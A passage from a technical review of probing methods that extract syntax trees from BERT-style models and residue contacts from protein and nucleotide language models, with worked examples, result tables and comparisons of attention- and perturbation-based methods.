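To find out whether BERT's trees are useful even where they differ from human ones, Wu and colleagues tried them in sentiment analysis. In *I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great*, a system has to recognise that the opinion is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. They used an existing network that gives a word more weight if it is close to *fajitas* in a dependency tree, and compared several sources for the distances. This time they chose the root from the matrix and added a preference for short links. The numbers are accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

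| Source of the distances | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trees from a parser | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| Trees from BERT | 76.0 | 81.2 |
| Positions in the sentence | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| Chains | 74.4 | 80.8 |

BERT's trees do as well as a parser's, but the restaurant review results are too close to show which trees are better. All four accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other, which is four or five of the 1,120 test examples.

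On laptop reviews, BERT's trees lead the chains by 1.6 points, or about ten of 638 examples. The last two rows use nearly the same information, because the number of links between two words in a chain is just the number of positions between them. Yet they differ by 0.8 points, half of BERT's lead, so incidental details of the setup can apparently make a difference of that size.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Does syntax matter?*, repeated the experiment with three sentiment networks and with trees from both BERT and RoBERTa. The trees from perturbed masking did about as well as chains on most datasets, and a parser's trees usually did better. With the network that Wu and colleagues had used, accuracy on laptop reviews was 75.9% with the parser's trees, 73.8% with BERT's trees and 73.4% with chains. BERT's trees therefore provided 0.4 points of the parser's 2.5-point gain over chains,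 whereas in the earlier experiment they provided nearly all of it. The extraction method may explain the difference. Dai and colleagues used the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which gives less accurate trees than Eisner's, and took hidden states from the eleventh layer.

Trees from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the sentiment task gave the best results, beating the parser's trees by about 1.1 points on average. The fine-tuned trees tend to link the thing under review directly to the adjective that expresses an opinion about it. Such links help a sentiment classifier whether or not they are grammatical, so a tree can become more useful without describing grammar better. RoBERTa with a simple classifier and no tree also matched or came close to the best published results.

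Even trees that contain no grammar can be useful. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) tested networks that process a sentence along its parse tree, replacing the parse trees with balanced, left-branching or right-branching trees. On all ten tasks, these replacements did about as well as real parse trees or better.

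## Scoring whole phrases by perturbing them

An impact matrix scores pairs of words, so a parser such as MART has to infer phrases indirectly. Li and Lu score every possible phrase directly. They adapt constituency tests, which linguists use to decide whether a string of words is a constituent, meaning a phrase or clause that works as a unit. Take *the kite* in *She flew the kite yesterday*:

- One word can replace it, as in *She flew it yesterday*.
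- It can stand alone, for example as the answer to *What did she fly?*
- It can move, as in *The kite, she flew yesterday*.

A linguist judges whether the result of each test is still grammatical, and *flew the* fails all three. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* automates that judgement by training RoBERTa on 5 million sentences to tell real sentences from corrupted ones. Li and Lu instead measure how much each change alters a masked model's hidden states, without training anything.

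### From a test to a score

Each span of words needs four altered inputs. The inputs below follow Li and Lu's method, with □ for the mask symbol, but the distortion scores are invented:

| Change | Input for *the kite* | Distortion | Input for *flew the* | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the span | She flew □ yesterday | 8 | She □ kite yesterday | 20 |
| Mask its context | □ the kite □ | 10 | □ flew the □ | 16 |
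| Move it to the front | the kite, She flew, yesterday | 24 | flew the, She, kite yesterday | 40 |
| Move it to the end | She flew, yesterday, the kite | 30 | She, kite yesterday, flew the | 36 |

A single mask replaces the span or a stretch of context, however many words it had. The distortion compares the remaining words' hidden states with their states in the original sentence:

d(H, H̃) = ‖H − H̃‖² / T

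H and H̃ hold the states before and after the change, with one row for each of the T words compared. The double bars with the exponent mean squaring every difference and adding the results. Replacing the span gives one score, for the surrounding words, and masking the context gives one score, for the span. Each movement gives three scores, one for each part of the sentence, and the table shows the sum of the three. The average of the eight scores is 9 for *the kite* and 14 for *flew the*.

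Replacing a true phrase with one mask should cause little distortion because the other words depend on the phrase mainly as a whole. Its meaning also comes mostly from its own words, so it should change little when the phrase loses its context or moves elsewhere. Cutting out *flew the* should cause more distortion because it separates an article from its noun.

Longer spans tend to have lower distortion whether or not they are phrases. Li and Lu therefore compare each span only with others of the same length in the sentence:

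d̂(i, j) = d(i, j) / √(sum of d² over all spans of that length)

If the other two-word spans, *She flew* and *kite yesterday*, have distortions of 14 and 16, the square root is 27. The scores are then 0.33 for *the kite* and 0.52 for *flew the*.

A tree's score is the sum of the normalized scores of its spans, and the best tree has the lowest sum. Chart parsing finds it by working from short spans to long ones. If i, j and k number the gaps between words, the best score for the span from i to j is

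s\*(i, j) = min over k of [s\*(i, k) + s\*(k, j)] + d̂(i, j)

Single words can count as 0 because every tree contains all of them. For *flew the kite*, suppose d̂ is 0.50. Cutting after *flew* gives 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83, while cutting after *the* gives 0.52 + 0.50 = 1.02. The parser stores the lower total and its cut, then reuses them for every longer span that contains *flew the kite*. This saves a lot of computation, since a ten-word sentence has 4,862 binary trees but only 45 spans of two or more words. It also guarantees the lowest total, whereas MART chooses each cut before evaluating how to split the resulting parts.

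Running the language model takes up most of the computation. With four inputs per span, a 20-word sentence requires about 750 runs, compared with 210 for perturbed masking.

### Results in English

These are the scores on the Penn Treebank test set, using BERT-base. The rows below the first show the percentage of each phrase type that the trees recover.

| | Li and Lu | MART | Right-branching trees |
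|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 49.0 | 42.1 | 39.8 |
| Noun phrases | 65 | 45 | 25 |
| Prepositional phrases | 74 | 51 | 42 |
| Adverb phrases | 64 | 57 | 38 |
| Adjective phrases | 46 | 48 | 28 |
| Verb phrases | 39 | 47 | 72 |
| Subordinate clauses | 49 | 52 | 69 |

The method finds far more noun and prepositional phrases than MART but fewer verb phrases. Li and Lu suggest that it does well on noun, prepositional and adverb phrases because their meaning usually doesn't depend on context. A verb phrase is harder to separate from the sentence, since moving *flew the kite* takes the verb away from its subject, *she*.

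The lead over earlier methods depends on the model. The strongest competitor, Taeuk Kim's 2022 ensemble of attention heads, trails by 6.0 points with BERT-base but by only 1.3 with RoBERTa-base and 1.6 with RoBERTa-large. The 49.0 may also be hard to reproduce exactly. In *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences*, Chen, Bollegala and colleagues (2024) got 46.4 when they ran the released code.

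Li and Lu took each model's hidden states from the layer with the best F1 on a development set of annotated trees, which was layer 10 of 12 for BERT-base. The best layer in eight other languages was always 10 or 11, so someone without a treebank could reasonably use one of those. They also squared the norm because squaring did better in preliminary tests on the Penn Treebank. Without squaring, BERT-base scores 47.6, and the average over the other languages doesn't change.

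Substitution, context masking and movement all contribute to the result. With BERT-base, substitution alone scores 25.4, context masking 37.6 and movement 40.6, so only movement beats right-branching trees, and only slightly. The combined score falls to 40.9 without movement, 44.2 without context masking and 47.2 without substitution.

Li and Lu also tried scoring each span with a single test. Using only the most favourable test gave 41.6, and using only the least favourable gave 40.7. *Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis* (2021) found instead that the most favourable test worked better than an average. That system used a trained model of grammaticality, whose individual scores may be more reliable than a single distortion score.

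### Results in other languages

With multilingual BERT, the method beat earlier methods without training in six of eight languages. Li and Lu don't list trivial trees for these languages, but Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, do. Their own system, Hol-PCFG, learns a grammar from sentences without annotated trees. All the numbers are F1:

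| Language | Li and Lu | Best earlier method without training | Better of left- and right-branching | Hol-PCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 44.0 | 41.6 | 17.9 | 33.7 |
| French | 48.7 | 45.6 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| German | 40.8 | 40.3 | 14.7 | about 49 |
| Hebrew | 50.4 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 45.6 |
| Hungarian | 39.1 | 40.4 | 13.3 | 43.9 |
| Korean | 43.7 | 49.8 | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Polish | 53.3 | 51.4 | 34.2 | 47.2 |
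| Swedish | 46.3 | 39.3 | 30.4 | 44.6 |

The margin over trivial trees is 16 to 26 points, compared with 9 in English, though differences in data preparation could affect this gap. This is stronger evidence than the English result, because a method that only reproduced English branching would do badly in Basque or Hungarian. The method also beats Hol-PCFG in five of the eight languages, but Hol-PCFG is far ahead in English, scoring 64.6. Multilingual BERT's much larger training corpus may help where the treebank is small.

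German is an outlier in the ablations. Leaving out movement raised its development-set score from 43.9 to 45.7. Li and Lu attribute this to German having less flexible word order than English, but linguists usually describe German word order as freer.

### Measuring sensitivity without building a phrase tree

*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021) uses a distortion measure similar to Li and Lu's to test BERT's sensitivity to phrases. Alleman and colleagues swapped two spans in a sentence, put the resulting states back in the original order and measured how much they had changed. Swapping two phrases caused less distortion than swapping two non-phrases of the same lengths, even in the words that stayed in place. This supports Li and Lu's central assumption without relying on a tree extraction algorithm.

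Alleman and colleagues found that swapping verb phrases caused more distortion than swapping noun phrases, and a clear difference remained in the middle layers after they controlled for length. Li and Lu's poor results on verb phrases are therefore probably not just an artifact of their parser.

Alleman and colleagues also swapped neighbouring words. Distortion increased with the words' distance in the constituency tree, especially in later layers. Words in the same phrase tend to occur together more often, but the effect of phrase boundaries remained when they controlled for mutual information. Changes in attention weights explained part of the sensitivity to tree distance. Four other pretrained models gave similar results, while untrained models showed about the same distortion for every kind of swap.

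Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, asked whether shuffling words changes the dependency trees that classifier-free probes produce. They made 10,000 sentence pairs for each of three kinds of shuffle in English, Swedish and Russian. The first reorders words within a short phrase (*He did not go school to yesterday*), the second moves whole clauses, and the third shuffles the entire sentence. They extracted trees from attention weights and from impact matrices, supplying the correct root, and measured how much UUAS fell.

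Trees from multilingual BERT and from the encoder of multilingual BART changed little unless the whole sentence was in random order. BART's trees generally changed less, which fits its training, since that partly involves restoring shuffled text. In Swedish, its trees sometimes improved after shuffling. More attention heads were insensitive to shuffling in Russian, where subject, verb and object can come in any order. Replacing the models' information about word positions with random numbers also made little difference to trees from attention.

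A small fall in UUAS could mean that the model recovers the intended structure of *go school to*, or that the probe links words that often occur together, whatever their order. UUAS also can't fall far for a head that finds few correct links to begin with. The models' probabilities for the sentences did fall as the shuffling became more severe, so the models are sensitive to changes that the trees largely fail to show.

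Word order matters much more during training. Vigneaux and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences. A trained probe recovered trees from it with a UUAS of at most 0.093, compared with 0.815 for BERT-base.

### Later work and causal models

Li and Lu tested only masked models. With a causal model, the substitution test would check only the words after the span. Later researchers have mostly avoided this problem by studying the text that causal models generate.

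Chen and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 to rewrite a sentence in several ways, such as turning it into a question or the passive, while keeping its basic meaning. A span's score is the share of rewrites that contain it word for word. *The kite* appears in all three of *Yesterday, she flew the kite*, *The kite was flown by her yesterday* and *It was the kite that she flew yesterday*, so it scores 1. *Flew the* appears only in the first, so it scores 0.33. The parser then finds the tree with the highest total span score.

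This needs only a few dozen rewrites per sentence, regardless of length. It gives an F1 of 52.9 in English and an average of 50.1 in the eight other languages Li and Lu used. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Li and Lu's method averages 45.7 in those eight languages. Noun phrases again do better than verb phrases, and they recur more often even when the two have the same length.

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, used deletion instead. They showed people and chatbots one example, in which a man shortens *She had an idea* to *She had*, and asked how he would shorten another sentence. On one set of English sentences, people deleted a complete constituent 93% of the time and ChatGPT did so 87% of the time. On Chinese versions with the same structure, the figures were 97% and 43%. In a broader version of the test, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and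 Llama 3 gave generally similar results to ChatGPT. Repeating the task with many different examples produced enough deletions to build a tree, and the tree accounted for about 80% of the deletions. However, the example always removed a constituent, so the task hinted at the rule.

Perturbation can also help recover dependency trees. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, replace words with others of the same category and use attention from the whole set of sentences. Their method found 79.5% of long-distance links between subjects and verbs, compared with 8.9% for an earlier method.

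### Knowledge in the model or linguistics in the probe

Li and Lu's parser and MART can both use BERT-base, so the seven-point difference between them must come from the probe. The probe's effect is even clearer in Chen and colleagues' results. When they asked GPT-3.5 to write the parse tree itself, it scored 36.2, below right-branching trees and almost 17 points below the trees derived from its rewrites. Both cases support Wu and colleagues' argument that such scores are only a lower bound.

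But the better probes also build in more linguistic knowledge. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* acknowledges that its method is "not tabula rasa", because the researchers specify the tests. Li and Lu also specify their tests, which define what a phrase is but not which words form one or whether English branches left or right.

The parser's own preferences don't explain the score either. Each length has the same total of squared scores, so the few long spans cost more each than the many short ones. If distortion depended only on length, [[She flew] [the kite]] would score 2.15 and the right-branching tree 2.28, so the parser would choose the balanced tree. Balanced trees score only 18.5 on the Penn Treebank. Li and Lu don't report a result for an untrained BERT, but Alleman and colleagues' uniform distortions suggest that it would score closer to 18.5 than to 49.0. Most of the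 difference would then come from what BERT learned in training. (This preference against long spans may also cost the method some verb phrases.)

BERT could still have learned something simpler than a grammar. In Language Log's *Latent trees*, the linguist Mark Liberman shows that counts of neighbouring words can reveal some phrases. In a large collection of medical text, *sickle cell* occurs 10,561 times and *cell anemia* 2,422 times, so the counts correctly group *sickle cell anemia* as [[sickle cell] anemia]. A commenter on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) makes a similar objection to the deletion experiment, arguing that a model could pick out cohesive chunks without representing a whole nested tree. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT still favoured constituents in grammatical nonsense sentences, and Alleman and colleagues' control for mutual information also counts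 against the simplest version of this explanation. But neither result rules out that the models rely on subtler statistics, and Li and Lu's method is strongest on noun and prepositional phrases, which are often cohesive chunks. It does worse than right-branching trees on verb phrases and subordinate clauses, which more often contain other phrases.

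## A test with measurable answers: protein language models

Treebanks record linguists' decisions, so when a probe's tree disagrees with a treebank, it is often unclear which is wrong. This problem is largely absent with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, each written as a letter. A protein language model is a transformer trained on these strings of letters, usually to predict masked ones, and its training data include no shapes. A probe should link the pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, which laboratory experiments can identify.

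A model can learn about contacts from sequences alone because touching amino acids constrain each other's evolution. If a positively charged amino acid sits against a negatively charged one, a mutation that flips one charge may damage the protein unless a second mutation flips the other. In related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution. The classical way to find contacts is to align thousands of related sequences and fit a Potts model, a graphical model with a table of couplings for each pair of positions. Like the graphs that Zhang and Hashimoto used for text, it separates direct dependence from dependence that runs through other positions.

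### Contacts and how to score them

Two amino acids are usually counted as in contact if a chosen carbon atom in one is within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of the corresponding atom in the other. Some researchers use 10 ångströms and a different atom, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

The standard measure is precision over the top L/2 long-range pairs, where L is the number of amino acids in the protein. The researcher ranks all pairs at least 24 positions apart by score, takes the top L/2, and calculates the share that are contacts. A protein of 100 amino acids has 2,926 such pairs, and the list contains 50 of them. If 31 of the 50 are contacts, the precision is 0.62. Few pairs of amino acids touch, so a random list would have a precision close to zero.

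This test avoids two of the problems with trees. Linking neighbours doesn't raise the score, because pairs of neighbours are excluded, and no extraction algorithm can bias the result, because the ranked list is scored directly. However, the score ignores contacts further down the list, and the measured answer can be incomplete. *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes a protein that works in pairs. Some of the contacts the model predicted don't occur within a single copy of the protein, but do occur between the two copies.

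Before ranking the pairs, most methods correct for background signal. Some positions have high scores with nearly every other position, for reasons unrelated to contact. The average product correction (APC) subtracts the score one would expect from the totals alone:

corrected score = Sᵢⱼ − (total of row i × total of column j) / total of the whole table

Suppose the table adds up to 1,000. One pair scores 12, and its row and column totals are 100 and 60, so its expected score is 6 and its corrected score is 6. Another pair scores 9, but its row and column totals are 40 and 50, so its expected score is 2 and its corrected score is 7. After the correction, the second pair ranks above the first.

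### Reading contacts from attention

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) checked whether each attention weight above 0.3 joined two amino acids in contact, meaning within 8 ångströms of each other and at least six positions apart in the sequence. In the best head of each of five models, 44.5% to 63.2% of these weights fell on contacts, compared with 1.3% of all amino acid pairs in the data. The researchers corrected for testing many heads, compared the results with shuffled weights, and left out attention to the separator token.

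Clark and colleagues' accuracy for text measures recall, while this score measures how much of a head's strong attention is on contacts. A head could score well with a few strong links and still miss most of the contacts. Vig and colleagues also stress that their results are associations and don't establish that the models use these heads to make predictions.

Rao and colleagues turned attention into a full contact predictor, using ESM-1b, a masked model with 660 heads. They made each head's table symmetric, applied APC, and trained a logistic regression to combine the tables into a probability of contact for each pair. The regression has one weight per head, plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Trained on 20 proteins with known structures, it used 102 of the heads. They tested it on 14,842 other proteins and compared it with Gremlin, a standard program for fitting Potts models.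 The numbers are long-range precision in percent:

| Source of the scores | Precision |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 38.1 |
| Average of the best five heads | 45.2 |
| Average of the best ten heads | 49.4 |
| Regression trained on 20 proteins | 53.3 |
| Regression trained on one protein | 50.6 |
| Regression trained on Gremlin's predictions | 51.3 |
| Gremlin, with the sequences ESM-1b was trained on | 43.1 |
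| Gremlin, with larger alignments | 52.2 |

The regression is a trained classifier, though a very small one. A single protein is nearly enough to train it (results vary a good deal with the choice of protein), so it can hardly be learning what contacts look like from the labels. The version trained on Gremlin's predictions uses no measured structures and loses only two points. Researchers may therefore be able to choose good heads without measured contacts, provided another method can supply approximate ones.

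Precision also rose steadily as each model got better at predicting masked amino acids. Hoover and colleagues found no such reliable relation for CPMI trees on text. The difference suggests that contacts are more useful for predicting amino acids than treebank links are for predicting words.

### The categorical Jacobian

The protein counterpart of an impact matrix comes from Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The categorical Jacobian replaces the slight change with a complete swap of one amino acid for another:

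1. Run the model on the original sequence. At each position, record its logits, the 20 scores that a softmax would turn into probabilities for the 20 amino acids.
2. Replace the amino acid at position i with another one, run the model again, and subtract the original logits from the new ones at every position.
3. Repeat this for each alternative amino acid and each position. Every pair of positions now has a 20-by-20 block of numbers, with a row for each amino acid placed at i and a column for each amino acid whose logit might change at j.
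4. Centre the numbers by subtracting averages, and make the table symmetric.
5. Reduce each block to a single score by squaring its entries, adding them up and taking the square root.
6. Apply APC and rank the pairs.

Here is a block for an invented alphabet with only two amino acids, one positive and one negative. The original sequence has the positive amino acid at position i. Changing it to the negative one raises the logit for the positive amino acid at position j by 4 and lowers the logit for the negative one by 4.

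| Amino acid placed at i | Change for positive at j | Change for negative at j | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (the original) | 0 | 0 | −2, 2 |
| Negative | 4 | −4 | 2, −2 |

The score is √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. The centred block shows that the model predicts opposite charges at the two positions.

Computing the Jacobian means trying 19 alternative amino acids at each position, so a protein of length L takes 19L runs plus one for the original. For 300 amino acids, that is 5,701 runs. Perturbed masking would take 45,150, because it needs a separate input for every pair of positions. The Jacobian leaves the target visible, so a single run shows the effect of a substitution at every other position. It takes fewer runs than perturbed masking for sequences of 38 or more amino acids.

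Zhang and colleagues found that small changes to the input hardly affected the output of ESM-2, a family of masked protein language models, and that full substitutions gave the most accurate contact predictions. They also considered comparing double mutations with single ones, but this would require far too much computation for a large model, and single mutations were enough.

The same procedure applied to a Potts model returns exactly the model's fitted couplings, so one can compare a neural network directly with the classical method. On 1,431 proteins, the Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 had an average precision of 0.80. A classical estimate from alignments scored 0.67, and a contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention scored 0.87. The network's couplings became more similar to the classical ones as model size increased, up to about 150 million parameters. But the proteins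 all had more than 1,000 known relatives, which makes them easier than average for every method that relies on evolutionary data.

Other researchers now use the Jacobian as a measuring tool. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compress ESM-2's hidden states into a small number of active features and use the Jacobian to check that the compressed version still encodes the protein's contacts.

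### Attention against perturbation on unseen proteins

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. The attention method takes the unweighted average of the ten heads that best find contacts in ten proteins with known structures.

The test set consists of proteins that the model is unlikely to have seen. Thorstenson began with 553 proteins whose structures became public after the release of ESM-2's training data, and removed any with a close match in a database of known sequences. Only 56 passed. Of these, 39 were long enough for the test, and ten of those went into choosing the heads, leaving 29. The second column of results comes from 200 proteins in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. All the scores are for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2:

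| Source of the scores | 29 unseen proteins | Older benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten chosen heads | 0.459 | 0.762 |
| Best single head | 0.396 | 0.678 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.369 | 0.733 |
| Average of all heads in the last 30% of layers | 0.303 | – |
| Average of all 660 heads | 0.163 | – |

The ten heads beat the Jacobian by 9 points on the unseen proteins, while the difference between the Jacobian and the best single head isn't statistically significant. The ten heads also beat the Jacobian in three other models, by 6 to 9 points, but those tests used the same 29 proteins, so they aren't independent confirmations. The attention method took a twentieth of a second per protein, compared with about 30 seconds for the Jacobian.

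However, unlike the Jacobian, the attention method uses labels. Without labels, averaging all the heads gives less than half the Jacobian's precision, and averaging only the heads in late layers still gives lower precision than the Jacobian. So the Jacobian is the best of these methods when no structures are known, but the attention method is better with a few labelled examples. In a separate test on the older benchmark, heads chosen with three proteins did as well as heads chosen with 50.

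A regression like Rao and colleagues', trained on 50 proteins, scored 0.457, so choosing the heads matters more than weighting them. Rao and colleagues' own regression beat their ten-head average by 4 points, but they used a different model and tested it on thousands of proteins, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

Combining the Jacobian with the chosen heads didn't improve on the heads alone. The two methods often pick different pairs, but Thorstenson found no evidence that the Jacobian contains information about contacts that these heads lack.

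**Memorization.** The attention method scores 30 points lower on the unseen proteins than on the older benchmark, and the Jacobian scores 36 points lower. Thorstenson treats these drops as an upper limit on how much overlap between the training and test data raised the older scores, because the newer proteins may also be harder. The definition of contact also differs between the two sets. The limit is 8 ångströms in both, but the distance is measured from different atoms, and the atom used for the newer set probably gives fewer contacts.

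ESM-2 was never trained on structures, so it can't have memorized the contacts themselves. It may have learned the sequences of the test proteins and their relatives, and hence which positions change together. A Potts model needs the same information and gets it from an alignment. The fall in precision therefore shows how much ESM-2 depends on having seen a protein's family. Rao and colleagues had already found that ESM-1b was more accurate for proteins with more known relatives.

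Still, the effect is large enough to change comparisons between models. With the attention method, the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 leads the 650-million-parameter version by 2.8 points on the older benchmark, but by only 0.4 on unseen proteins.

Both methods fail on two causal protein models from the ProGen2 family. On the older benchmark, the larger model (6.4 billion parameters) scored 0.193 with its best attention head, 0.112 with ten heads and 0.056 with a version of the Jacobian that measures changes in hidden states. The smaller model, tested on 50 proteins, scored below 0.04 with every method. Causal training is an obvious possible explanation, but ProGen2 also differs from the other models in its training data and design, and Thorstenson doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

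The hidden-state version may also help explain why Wu and colleagues got better trees from hidden states (Dist) than from the true word's probability (Prob). In ESM-2, hidden states and logits give almost the same contacts, with precisions of 0.732 and 0.733 on the older benchmark. The logits cover all 20 amino acids, so Prob's poor results on text may come from using only one word's probability rather than from using the model's output.

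### What the model has stored

High precision doesn't reveal how a model finds contacts. It might have learned some of the physics of folding, or it might have stored facts about protein families. Zhang and colleagues argue against physics with the example of proteins that cells make in shortened versions. One shortened form of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices, which should leave water-repelling parts exposed and probably prevent it from folding normally. A structure predictor built on ESM-2 nevertheless gave it almost the same shape as the corresponding part of the complete protein. (There are no measured structures for these shortened forms, so the expected failure to fold is itself a prediction.)

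They then tested how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs. They masked everything except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed more of the sequence around them. They used the trained contact predictor for this test because it is faster than the Jacobian. For segments 50 to 100 positions apart, half of the pairs regained their contacts by the time 22 amino acids were visible on the outer side of each segment. Revealing the same number at random was much less effective.

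The contacts often returned all at once. In one bacterial protein, a contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours visible on each side and fully present with 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 looks up pairs of familiar segments, each pair linked to statistics about how its segments interact. Recognizing a whole protein may sometimes help, but it isn't necessary.

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, test this another way, by renaming the amino acids. They apply the same substitution code throughout. For example, every lysine becomes a proline and every glutamate a tryptophan. Two positions that alternated between lysine–glutamate and glutamate–lysine across a family now alternate between proline–tryptophan and tryptophan–proline. The substitution changes the letters but leaves the dependence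 between positions unchanged.

A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment must give the same contacts, because renaming only rearranges the rows and columns of each 20-by-20 block, and a sum of squares doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Batra and Keluskar prove this for two standard fitting methods, provided that the method treats all amino acids alike and the gap symbol isn't renamed.

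For language models, they compared the top L/2 pairs before and after renaming, counting pairs at least 12 positions apart because their proteins were short. The numbers are the share of the original predictions that survived:

| Model | All 20 letters renamed at random | Letters exchanged within similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
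| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

ESM-2's average of 0.015 over nine proteins is about chance level. In the last column, amino acids are swapped only with chemically similar ones, such as lysine with arginine, and five of the 20 are not renamed. On the protein ubiquitin, random renaming reduced ESM-2's precision from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's precision stayed at 0.316. Larger versions of ESM-2 handled swaps between similar amino acids better, but not random renaming.

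The choice of replacement letters affects the predictions even when the number of changes is the same. In the protein cytochrome c, exchanges within groups changed 76 of the 104 positions and preserved 0.699 of the predictions, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved 0.013. The results also don't depend on the Jacobian, since ESM-2's trained contact predictor kept 0.028 after random renaming and 0.793 after exchanges within groups. But similarity doesn't always protect the predictions, since exchanges within groups preserved only 0.071 in protein G, another of the nine.

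Batra and Keluskar argue that the loss of contacts can't be explained only by renamed sequences being unlike the training data, though any model can fail on unfamiliar input. They measured unfamiliarity as the fall in the probability that ESM-2 gives to a sequence, and found that it is associated with the loss of contacts (a rank correlation of −0.70). But with random renaming, unfamiliarity stops rising once six letters have new names, while the share of surviving predictions continues to fall, from 0.354 to 0.015. With exchanges within groups, unfamiliarity keeps rising but most of the contacts survive.

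This reply is only partly convincing. A probability score may level off because the model's predictions are already close to chance, so the score can't reflect any further strangeness in the input. The objection is also especially strong for ESM-2, which processes one sequence at a time. A single sequence contains no information about which positions change together, so ESM-2 must rely on statistics stored during training, which are tied to particular letters. The Potts model is instead fitted to a complete renamed alignment.

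MSA Transformer provides a fairer test because it reads an alignment as part of its input, so it could in principle work out the dependencies from the renamed sequences. It mostly fails to do so. Together with the segment experiments, this result supports the view that these models recognize familiar amino acid patterns and recall the dependencies associated with them. The patterns still come from coevolution in the training data, but the models don't recompute it from the input as a Potts model would.

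### Dependency maps from DNA and RNA

DNA and RNA are chains of nucleotides, each of which is one of four types. In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (2025), Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues change each nucleotide to each of the three alternatives and record how the model's odds for each nucleotide at every other position change. If a substitution lowers the probability of an A elsewhere from 0.9 to 0.1, the odds fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The score for a pair of positions is the logarithm of the largest such factor, whether the odds rise or fall.

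Transfer RNA, a small molecule that cells use to build proteins, folds into a well-known structure in which certain nucleotides pair up. Across 172 transfer RNAs from yeast, the dependency scores identified these pairs almost perfectly. Masking the first nucleotide instead of substituting it worked less well, as did using gradients.

For longer RNA molecules, the team compared a model's dependency map with the predictions of a version of the same model that its developers had trained to predict pairs. The trained version was better at ordinary pairs. For the unusual contacts that occur only in the full three-dimensional fold, the dependency map scored 0.80 and the trained version 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training labels didn't include such contacts, so the trained version had learned to ignore information that the original model contained. A dependency map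 can also show two alternative folds at once, as it does for an *E. coli* RNA that switches between them, whereas a tree extraction algorithm would return only one.

Dependency maps also contain errors. Some models divide DNA into tokens of six nucleotides, and their maps contain false six-by-six blocks because nucleotides in the same token seem to depend on each other. Evo, a causal model, produces false dependencies at the start of a transfer RNA, probably because the first few nucleotides don't provide enough context to identify the molecule. Running the model on both DNA strands and keeping the larger score reduces this problem. Duplicated stretches of DNA also produce strong dependencies, because one copy helps predict the other even if the two never touch.

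*Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* finds that the Jacobian is noisy on RNA models and proposes another perturbation method with a better signal-to-noise ratio. It also reports memorization in the structure benchmarks commonly used for such models.

### What carries over to text

The protein results show that a table of pairwise scores can recover structure a model was never trained on, including links between distant positions. So the weak results on text can't be due to a general failure of classifier-free probes. They are more likely due to a difference between proteins and text: contact between two amino acids directly makes them depend on each other, whereas grammar is only one of many reasons one word predicts another.

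The protein results also support treating the text scores as lower bounds. With the same model and proteins, precision ranges from 0.163 to 0.459 depending on how one reads the attention weights. Someone who tried only the average of all heads would badly underestimate what ESM-2 contains.

Some of these techniques might help with text. APC subtracts the expected score to correct for positions that affect all the others, much as the main verb does in BERT's impact matrices, so it could reduce the number of words wrongly attached to the root. It might not help with attention, since Thorstenson found that APC changed the precision of ESM-2's heads by less than half a point. Full substitution is harder to apply to text because BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Trying every alternative for every word is impractical, so a researcher would have to sample.

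The loss of 30 to 36 points on unseen proteins suggests that results on text may also depend on whether the training data included the test sentences. The *Wall Street Journal* sentences in the Penn Treebank are decades old, and newer language models may have been trained on many of them. If a model has memorized a sentence, it can predict a masked word from almost any part of the rest, and its impact scores may have little to do with grammar. A test that avoids this problem would need newly written sentences with new annotation.

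Renaming can be adapted to text because it compares a model's predictions with each other and so needs no measured answer. Where the protein test exchanges similar amino acids, the text version replaces words with others of the same grammatical category, turning *She flew the kite* into *She read the brick*. The grammar is unchanged, so a table that describes grammar should give the same links for both sentences. If the links change, the table depends on what the words mean or how often they occur together, even if it scores well against a treebank.

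## Reliability compared with classifier probes

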